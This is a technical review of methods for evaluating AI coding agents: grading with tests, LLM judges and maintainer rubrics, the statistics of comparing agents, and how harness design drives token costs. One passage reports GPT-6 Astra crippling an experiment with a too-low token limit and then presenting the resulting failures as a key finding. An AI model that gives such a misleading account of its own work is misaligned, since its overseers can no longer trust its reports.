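| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
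| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

More than a third of Opus 5.5's working patches failed on quality. The quality score, called the tasteful rate, is also useful for comparing models. Opus 4.8 passed the tests on slightly fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, so a team looking only at tests would have seen no reason to upgrade, but its tasteful rate was 12 points higher. The 2.5-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra means less, since it amounts to two or three tasks in a hundred.

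The judges may be biased towards models from their own companies. Both judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models take the first nine places by tasteful rate. Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth on basic solves but tenth on tasteful ones, which could reflect bias or could mean that its code fits the projects less well. GPT-5.4's patches did badly with a panel that included GPT-5.4, which counts against a strong bias towards a judge's own work. Comparing patches with an expert's solution also carries the same risk as Fullscript's similarity score.

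### FrontierCode and the maintainer's criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asks more directly whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Maintainers write down their requirements in advance, and software checks every attempt against them without a maintainer looking at the patches.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it satisfies.

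The criteria use several kinds of check:

- Ordinary hidden tests check behaviour, and shell commands run the project's build and style checks.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, just as fail-to-pass tests must.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that a change stays inside, say, one function.
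- When a correct patch uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests or the code so that the tests can run. This addresses the kind of fault OpenAI found in the pylint task.
- For style and design, a language model reads the patch against a written instruction from the maintainer.

In one task, the agent must send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer treated this flaw as a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have left a comment and merged the patch, so results on a benchmark built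 this way depend heavily on which flaws each author thinks should block a merge.

Each author tests the criteria with lazy and alternative solutions, much as Pigott's contributors do. The author then writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check whether the scoring separates better patches from worse ones. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over existing benchmarks, but they describe it inconsistently, in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds.

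Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method and makes the tasks larger. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also has more blockers, many of which test thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

The models' scores are further apart on the harder version. In the October launch results, Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on version 1.1 (54.6% to 47.5%) and by 19 on version 2.0 (45.5% to 26.3%). GPT-6 Astra came second on version 2.0 with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the best score in its comparison.

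That 49.1% is an average score, with zeros for patches that failed a blocker, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Since no patch can score above 100, at least 49.1% must have cleared the blockers, and the true share is higher if any patches that cleared them lost marks on style. The standard may also be stricter than what projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the merged version.

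Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the earlier version the verdict "Not enough info". Senior SWE-Bench provides some indirect support. The two benchmarks rank the six models they have in common in the same order, except that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon swap places. But Senior SWE-Bench's basic solve rate gives nearly the same order too, so the agreement may come mostly from correctness.

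### Epoch AI grades by hand

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded all the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

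*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the scoring in an earlier round, published in October. The score is the share of rubric items the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. A score of 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise the work if a person had submitted it. It also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, since the models may have satisfied the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who checked only that the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed this mistake.

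In that October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65%. The round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so one very good or very bad result could move an average by several points. If the November round was of similar size, its 17-point gap calls for some caution.

A merged index can also hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on the overall index, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI's work tasks include graphic design and research planning as well as coding, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore weak evidence of which one writes patches that a maintainer would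 prefer.

### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Known bias | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Slow to write, almost free to rerun | Same verdict each time if the tests are stable | Can fail a correct patch that uses other names, or pass an incomplete one | Does the patch do what the tests require without breaking what they cover? |
| People | Skilled time for every patch | METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human patches that projects had merged | Personal standards, and guesses about who wrote the patch | Would this team accept the patch? |
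| Model with a rubric | Slow to write a good rubric, cheap to rerun | Can vary between runs and between judges | May favour persuasive text, its own output or a patch that resembles the reference | Does the patch meet the criteria someone wrote down? |

Human review is too expensive for most large comparisons. The first FrontierCode had 150 tasks, and Cognition ran each model on them five times at every level of reasoning effort, producing 750 patches per model at each level. Each task takes 40 hours of a maintainer's time, but Cognition spends that time only once and can then grade any number of models.

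The main worry about using a model with a rubric as the judge is that its errors may all lean the same way. Such judges tend to favor plausible answers, which put Databricks off using them. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a particular problem when the judge and the agent under test use the same model. Averaging the scores of two judges from different companies, as Snorkel AI does, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A rubric limits the judge's discretion, but it can't cover faults that its author didn't anticipate.

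A team comparing agents on its own code can start with automated graders, using hidden tests to remove patches that don't work and a model with a rubric to grade the rest. Developers then review a random sample from both sides of the rubric's pass mark, without knowing which agent wrote each patch, and the team checks how often they agree with the model. The sample should also include some of the team's own merged patches as a baseline, as METR did. If the developers reject a third of those too, the team should adjust the agents' rejection rates to account for it.

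## How many tasks and repeat runs a comparison needs

Even with a perfect grader, one agent can outscore another by luck. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will pass some of them only once, and a different set of tasks would also change the scores. A team can estimate how much each source of luck affects the scores and use that to calculate how many tasks and repeat runs it needs.

### Why the same agent gets different results

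At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt can still give different replies because servers group requests and divide up the arithmetic differently each time. This changes the rounding slightly, which is sometimes enough to change which token ranks first.

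One changed token can decide whether an agent passes a task, because every later token depends on it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one trial continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the "search" trial, the agent searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the "check" trial, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and passed.

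To measure how much scores vary between identical runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in total. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which means two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A 2-point improvement measured with one run per agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

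Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and it can change the agent under test. At that setting, DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn variation that repeat runs would average out into variation they can't.

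The average resolve rate can stay steady while many individual results change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early agent with GPT-4. Each run resolved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% at least once. Between runs, some tasks flip from solved to unsolved and others flip the other way, so the changes mostly cancel out in the average. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found a median flip rate of 13% between reruns. On 445 easier tasks, only 6 to 8% flipped between one model's reruns.

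Stronger agents may vary less between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested much weaker models, so their 1.5-point figure may not apply to a team's own agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the spread between runs in a team's own setup before treating a gap of a few points as an improvement.

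### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents each attempt the same *n* tasks once, the difference between their scores comes only from tasks that one passes and the other fails. If the first agent alone passes *b* tasks and the second alone passes *c*, the difference in resolve rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

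In Fullscript's comparison of Claude Code and Pi, the two harnesses got different results on six of the 36 tasks, with Pi doing better on five and Claude Code on one. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those six tasks would be like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes, of which six have exactly five heads and one has six, so the chance of Pi winning at least five is 7/64. Claude Code would be just as likely to win at least five, so the test doubles this to 14/64, or about 0.22, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction.

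A 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06 and a 6–0 split gives 0.03, so the exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, however many tasks the agents attempted. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they checked. For Fullscript, mid-p is 14/64 − 6/64, or 0.125, which is still not significant.

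A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it also shows how large the difference could be. Under Miller's method, each task scores +1 if only Pi passed it, −1 if only Claude Code did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is Pi's lead of 11 percentage points. Dividing their standard deviation by √36 gives a standard error of 6.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13 points, either side of the average, from about −2 to +24 points. This is only approximate with six disagreements, but the result is clearly compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Comparing the two totals without pairing the tasks would have given a margin of 23 points instead of 13.

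### How many tasks are enough

A team can do a similar calculation before it runs anything. It has to guess the flip rate between the two agents, *f*, and choose the smallest true difference it wants to detect, *d*, both as proportions.

If the agents are equally good, the measured difference over *n* tasks has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*n*), so it counts as significant when it is larger than 1.96√(*f*/*n*). If the true difference is *d*, the measurements scatter around *d* with a standard deviation of √((*f* − *d*²)/*n*). For 80% of them to clear the threshold, *d* must be 0.84 of these standard deviations above it. Solving for *n* gives:

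n = (1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²))² / d²

With *f* = 0.13 and *d* = 0.05, the top of the fraction is about 1.01 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the team needs about 400 tasks. Medical researchers use the same formula. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used it to set the number of patients for comparing two screening tests.

The table uses two median flip rates from Liu and Han's hard tasks. The rate was 13% when they changed only the harness, the same as for a rerun, and 26% when they changed only the model.

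| True difference | Tasks needed at a 13% flip rate | Tasks needed at a 26% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,550 | 5,090 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 2,260 |
| 5 points | 405 | 810 |
| 10 points | 100 | 200 |
| 15 points | impossible | 90 |
| 20 points | impossible | 50 |

Some entries are impossible because the difference between two agents can't exceed the share of tasks on which they disagree. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. These figures are slightly too low, since Liu and Han found that the usual formula understates the smallest detectable difference by half a point to a point.

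Private benchmarks often have 30 to 50 tasks, which is too few for most close comparisons. At a 13% flip rate, 36 tasks produce about five disagreements, and the exact test needs at least six to reach significance. Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks and a similar flip rate, even the largest possible difference would reach significance at most 62% of the time. Two models disagree more often, but at a 26% disagreement rate, 50 tasks are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points, and 30 tasks only a gap of about 25.

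In Fullscript's second model comparison, which used 36 tasks, Opus was two tasks ahead of Sonnet. If that gap is real, confirming it would take roughly 660 tasks at a 26% flip rate. Opus was also 12 tasks ahead of Haiku, a gap large enough for 36 tasks to usually detect. A small benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out weak agents but seldom for choosing between the best two.

### Repeating trials or adding tasks

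Repeating trials reduces the uncertainty from an agent's changing behaviour on the same task. Adding tasks reduces that too, and also the uncertainty from having picked these tasks instead of others. Miller writes the variance of one agent's average score as:

(variance between tasks + average trial variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, the chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

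Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between tasks comes from difficulty that both agents share, and pairing removes it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a model scoring around 50% needs a lead of about 11 points for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

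A team can use flip rates to estimate roughly how much repeat runs would help. The flip rate between two agents is the average of their own rerun flip rates plus a stable part, which comes from tasks that suit one agent better than the other. Repeats shrink only the rerun part. By Liu and Han's medians, the flip rate between two models is 26%, and half of that is stable. Four trials per task would then help about as much as adding 60% more tasks, at four times the running cost. When only the harness changes, the flip rate is 13% and nearly all of it is rerun noise, so four trials per task would help almost as much as having four times as many tasks. The medians come from different pairs of runs on only 45 tasks, so a team should use its own numbers.

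For the same number of trials, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats. Running 400 tasks once beats running 100 tasks four times. The argument for repeats is that a good task can take hours to write and check, while another trial may cost a dollar or two.

Repeat runs cannot make up for a narrow set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task, which shows in detail how results vary on that task but gives little evidence of which agent would do better on another. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent and a 1-point gain about 36, but these estimates also apply only to the agents' performance on the same 500 tasks.

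Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks with at least five trials each. A LessWrong analysis, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries were within the noise. The agents were fairly consistent from trial to trial, so the author attributes the noise to the small number of tasks. Treating all 52,104 trials as independent would have made the uncertainty intervals half as wide as they should be and hidden this problem, because five trials on one task give much less information than one trial on each of five tasks.

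Repeat runs measure how consistent an agent is, which extra tasks can't do. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It passed 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The at-least-once rate may matter most to a developer who can easily check results and retry, while the all-five rate matters more to a team running agents unattended.

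### Where the variance comes from

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics, extends this accounting to agents, tasks and harnesses together. Srinivasan (2026) applied it to long agent tasks in *Deployment decision reliability*. According to Liu and Han, the average difference between agents explained less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task, meaning the tendency of particular agents to do well on particular tasks, explained 7 to 23%. Neither pairing nor repeat runs remove this interaction, so a small task set can favour an agent because it contains several tasks that suit that agent.

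Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and included the harness. They score the reliability of a ranking of models from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(nh))

*M* is the variance between models, *T* is the interaction of model and task, *H* is the interaction of model and harness, and *E* is the remaining variance. The benchmark has *n* tasks and *h* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *n* but does not change *H*/*h*. Most benchmarks use only two or three harnesses, so Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

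This limit applies to claims about a model in general. Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, but from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness. A team choosing between complete agents can therefore focus on tasks and leave out harnesses it will never use.

The high scores for fixed pairs describe the ranking of a whole field, from weak agents to strong ones. A benchmark can rank a wide field well and still fail to separate first place from second, so these scores don't conflict with the ties on Terminal-Bench.

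### A procedure for a small team

Suppose a team has 40 tasks and wants to know whether a new agent is better than its current one.

1. Run the current agent twice on all 40 tasks with nothing changed, and count the flips. If five tasks flip, a new agent's lead of one or two tasks means very little. The team should also read the logs of the flipped tasks, because an unstable test can cause flips too.

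2. Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision, and use the formula to see whether 40 tasks can detect it. Fix the number of trials before looking at any results. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, two harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run and a significant 3.4 points apart in the second. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

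3. Run both agents on the same tasks, with three trials per task if the budget allows. At $1 to $2 per trial, roughly what Fullscript and Databricks paid, 240 trials would cost $240 to $480. Average each agent's three results on a task, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the interval from the 40 differences. With Liu and Han's flip rates, the margin would be about 13 points either way for two models and perhaps 6 or 7 for two harnesses. McNemar's test is only for one trial per agent on each task. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both pairing and repeated trials.

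4. Report the interval together with the cost per solved task, which is the total spending, including failed trials, divided by the number of solved trials. If Claude Code had matched Pi's 22 solved tasks at Fullscript, its cost per solved task would have fallen only to $1.60, still well above Pi's $1.03, so Pi's cost advantage does not depend on the doubtful four-task lead.

5. If the interval includes zero, treat the result as a tie and choose on cost, speed or convenience. The agents may still differ, and a wide interval can't rule out a large gap. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty and different task weights left close comparisons unresolved more often than it reversed them.

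A team comparing many agents needs a stricter significance threshold. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level. It also helps to check which tasks produced a lead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

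## What a harness does at each step and what it costs

When two agents solve about the same number of tasks, people often choose between them on cost, and much of that cost depends on the harness. At every step (one query to the model, plus any tool calls that follow), the harness determines how much text the model has to process. In Liu and Han's comparison of three harnesses, the most expensive harness cost from a few percent more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model.

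*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source agents. The agents have between 0 and 37 tools and, between them, seven ways of handling a conversation that outgrows the context window. The paper leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it only as a compiled program. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Code using source code that leaked in March 2026, so those details may be out of date. It also covers Pi, the minimal harness that Databricks and Fullscript tried.

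| Part | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A dozen or more sections | One of nine, chosen by model name | 30 to 40 lines | A short template |
| Tools | 43, some loaded on demand | 17 | 7, of which 4 are on by default | 1, the shell |
| Editing | Exact match | Exact match, then looser ones | Exact match, ignoring some spacing and character variants | Shell commands |
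| Long conversations | Summary | Pruning and summary | Summary | Nothing |
| Subagents | Yes | Yes | Only through extensions | No |

The team behind SWE-agent wrote mini-SWE-agent as a research baseline, and its core is only about 100 lines of Python.

### The system prompt and tool definitions

Every query starts with a preamble of standing instructions (the system prompt) and tool definitions. Liu and Han measured preambles of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

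A long set of instructions can contradict itself. Anthropic found single requests to Claude Code that contained both an instruction to add documentation where appropriate and a ban on comments, so the model had to work out which to follow. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with one to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. It also moved instructions for code review and verification into skills that the model loads when needed.

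Anthropic says the strict rules were a compromise for older models, which often wrote incorrect comments without them. It gives no scores and doesn't say how small a loss its evaluations could detect, so there could have been a slight decline. The result is also weak evidence about smaller models or those from other companies, which may still need the longer instructions.

Tool definitions take up context too. Claude Code leaves some of them out of the preamble and gives the model a search tool for finding them. This saves tokens at every step, but to use an omitted tool, the model has to search for it without having its definition in context.

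### Finding and changing code

Eight of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, including OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, rely on the model to find the relevant code with text searches. A few others prepare a guide to the repository. Aider, for example, ranks files by how the rest of the code refers to them. Text search takes little compute and needs no preparation, but it fails if the model guesses a name that the code doesn't use or looks in the wrong place.

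To edit a file, Claude Code's model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the old text must appear exactly once in the file. In the Django username bug, the faulty pattern appears twice in `validators.py`, in one check for ASCII names and another for Unicode names. If the model quotes only the pattern, the tool returns an error and the model has to try again with more of the surrounding code.

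OpenCode's edit tool tries up to nine ways of matching the old text, so an edit can succeed even if the model gets the indentation wrong. Looser matching can also change the wrong lines. In mini-SWE-agent, the model edits through shell commands such as `sed`, which could fix both patterns at once. But if the model mistypes the search pattern, `sed` changes nothing and reports no error.

A dedicated edit tool also lets the harness check an edit before applying it. For example, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggests refusing an edit if the file has changed since the model last read it. A warning in the prompt can't replace such a check. The description of OpenCode's edit tool warns that editing an unread file will cause an error, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

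Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested whether dedicated tools help agents solve tasks. They built a harness with interchangeable parts and ran four open-weight models in 176 settings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In one comparison, they replaced the file and search tools with the shell alone.

Without the file tools, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, fell from 25.2% to 10.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench trials ended that way. The largest, Nemotron-3 550B, improved from 65.8% to 69.4%, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11 because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral Medium 3.5 lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained about 7 points (not statistically significant) on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most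 of its work through the shell. Removing the file tools also removed some automatic checks, such as a scan for errors after each edit, so these differences aren't due to the tools alone.

Stronger models seem to cope with either kind of interface. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on their 45 hard tasks. It passed 35 or 36 with all the tools, 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, and 34 without the shell.

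Restricting tools has a less predictable effect on cost. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex CLI to running code. On SWE-bench tasks, this changed the cost significantly for Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 but not for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They could restrict Codex CLI only by instruction, though its logs show that violations were rare.

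### Tool output, history and compaction

Because each query includes the whole history, a test run that prints thousands of lines can add to the cost of every later query. In Liu and Han's setup, mini-SWE-agent kept only the beginning and end of any output over 10,000 characters, so an important error in the middle could be lost. After an edit, OpenCode adds any errors that the project's language tools have found to the output, so the model can fix them before it runs the tests.

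Anthropic recommends letting the model write code that filters output before it enters the conversation. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Coding agents may gain less because they can already filter output with shell commands.

If the conversation outgrows the context window in mini-SWE-agent, the trial ends. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses solved only three of those 11 between them. Claude Code asks the model for a summary when the conversation comes within about 13,000 tokens of the limit, then restores up to five files. OpenCode can first remove old tool output, keeping the latest 40,000 tokens, and summarise only if that isn't enough.

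Compaction fails when the summary leaves out something the agent later needs. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the harness has to commit to a summary before anyone knows what the next question will be. The next compaction starts from that summary, so it can only lose more. An agent can reopen a file it has forgotten, but it may have no way to recover a developer's early request to leave a particular check alone.

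Fan and colleagues found that compaction (shortening the history) helps mainly by preventing the context window from overflowing. On SWE-bench Verified, their four compaction methods beat no compaction by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without compaction, 79% of trials overflowed the smaller window and 9% overflowed the larger one.

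The four methods had similar success rates, but removing old tool output first and summarising only when necessary was usually the cheapest. Fan and colleagues also gave models a tool for retrieving the removed output. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model ever used it.

A larger window makes overflow less likely but lets the agent keep more text in context for longer. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes sessions in which Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reached 277,000 tokens without compacting. With a window of a million tokens, it reached 688,000 and cost 53% more for the same answers. In the CTXAgent harness, the same model could trigger compaction itself. It compacted three or four times a session, always between problems, and never went above 80,000 tokens.

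*AutoCompact* (2026) reports that training a model to choose when to compact and how to continue afterwards improved its success at every budget tested. Pass rates fell when the harness ignored the trained model's requests to compact, so the gain doesn't come entirely from the extra training making the model better at coding.

### Response limits, subagents and stopping

Most harnesses or model providers also limit the length of a single response. A model that reasons for too long can hit this limit before it makes a tool call. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on 447 tasks, 34 trials ended this way and 33 of them failed, usually without any change to the code. The limit cut off responses in 52 of Claude Code's trials, but Claude Code normally asks the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the limit.

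Adding the same request to OpenCode raised the pass rate on 41 of the affected tasks only from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The unmodified harness also did much better on its second try at these tasks, because many of the cut-offs didn't happen again. Pi refuses to run any tool call in a cut-off response, because the arguments may look valid but be incomplete.

A subagent is another agent that works on part of the task in its own context window. The main agent sends it instructions, sometimes with a copy of the conversation, and gets back a report. This keeps a long search out of the main history, but the report may omit something important, and the user also pays for the subagent's own preamble and history. In Claude Code, a background subagent can't ask the user to approve an action, so the harness denies any action that needs approval. Anthropic reports that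 subagents improved Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs, which is a modest gain if they add much to the cost.

Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and Codex CLI all stop when the model replies without a tool call, while mini-SWE-agent waits for an explicit signal that the work is finished. A model can stop too early or get stuck repeating itself. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical tool calls in a row, and mini-SWE-agent can limit steps, cost and time. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for repetition in Claude Code or Pi.

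A written plan can change when an agent stops. Fan and colleagues compared agents with and without a tool for keeping a plan up to date. On SWE-bench Verified, the tool raised Nemotron-3 30B's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, largely because fewer trials ended before the model had edited anything. For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5, it cut costs by about 30%, mostly because they made fewer checks after an edit. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but neither drop was significant.

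Some parts of a harness remain after the problem they were meant to solve is gone. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit, so it added resets that cleared the context window. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

### Why a lighter harness can use more tokens

Suppose the preamble is *P* tokens long and each step adds *h* tokens to the conversation. The first query contains *P* tokens, the second *P* + *h*, the third *P* + 2*h*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total input is:

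total input = nP + hn(n − 1)/2

The first term, the cost of resending the preamble, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second, the cost of resending the history, grows roughly with the square of that number.

On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step adds 1,000 tokens in both harnesses, the formula gives:

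| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 16,600 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Steps | 104 | 141 |
| Total for the preamble | 1.7 million | 0.1 million |
| Total for the history | 5.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Total input | 7.1 million | 10.0 million |

The shorter preamble saves 1.6 million tokens, but the 37 extra steps add 4.5 million, and 15 extra steps would be enough to cancel the saving. Removing Claude Code's entire preamble would reduce its input by only about a quarter, so cutting the system prompt alone saves less than its size might suggest.

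In the trials, the conversation grew by about 1,308 tokens a step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent. Using these figures narrows the gap, with 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode averaged 88 steps and added 1,116 tokens at each, which gives about 4.9 million. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores compaction and averages don't show the long trials that use a disproportionate share of the tokens. Liu and Han's token counts confirm that mini-SWE-agent used the most on this model.

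For GLM-5.3-Flash, however, the size of each query affected token use more than the number of steps did. The model took 88 steps in Claude Code and 80 in mini-SWE-agent, but Claude Code sent an average of 75,000 tokens a step and mini-SWE-agent 46,000. That comes to 6.6 million tokens a task in Claude Code and 3.7 million in mini-SWE-agent.

The preamble accounts for only about half of that difference in query size. The average tool output was about the same length in both harnesses, but Claude Code kept far more of the model's own text in the history. Liu and Han think this text includes the model's reasoning, but they inferred that from the token counts and could not observe it directly.

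### Cached input and the final bill

Most of these tokens are repeats. Providers can save their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when the next query begins with the same text, which is called caching. If the cached price is a fraction *r* of the normal input price, and every repeated token comes from the cache, the input costs as much as this many full-price tokens:

P + h(n − 1) + r × (all the repeated tokens)

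In the example with 1,000 new tokens a step, about 98% of the input is repeated. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal price for cached tokens. At that rate, Claude Code's 7.1 million tokens would cost as much as 0.8 million at full price, and mini-SWE-agent's 10.0 million as much as 1.1 million. DeepSeek charges only 3.3%, which would reduce the totals to the equivalent of about 0.35 million and 0.47 million full-price tokens. Caching makes both harnesses much cheaper, but mini-SWE-agent still costs more. Liu and Han recalculated the costs for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the vendors' prices swapped, and the order of the harnesses stayed the same for both models.

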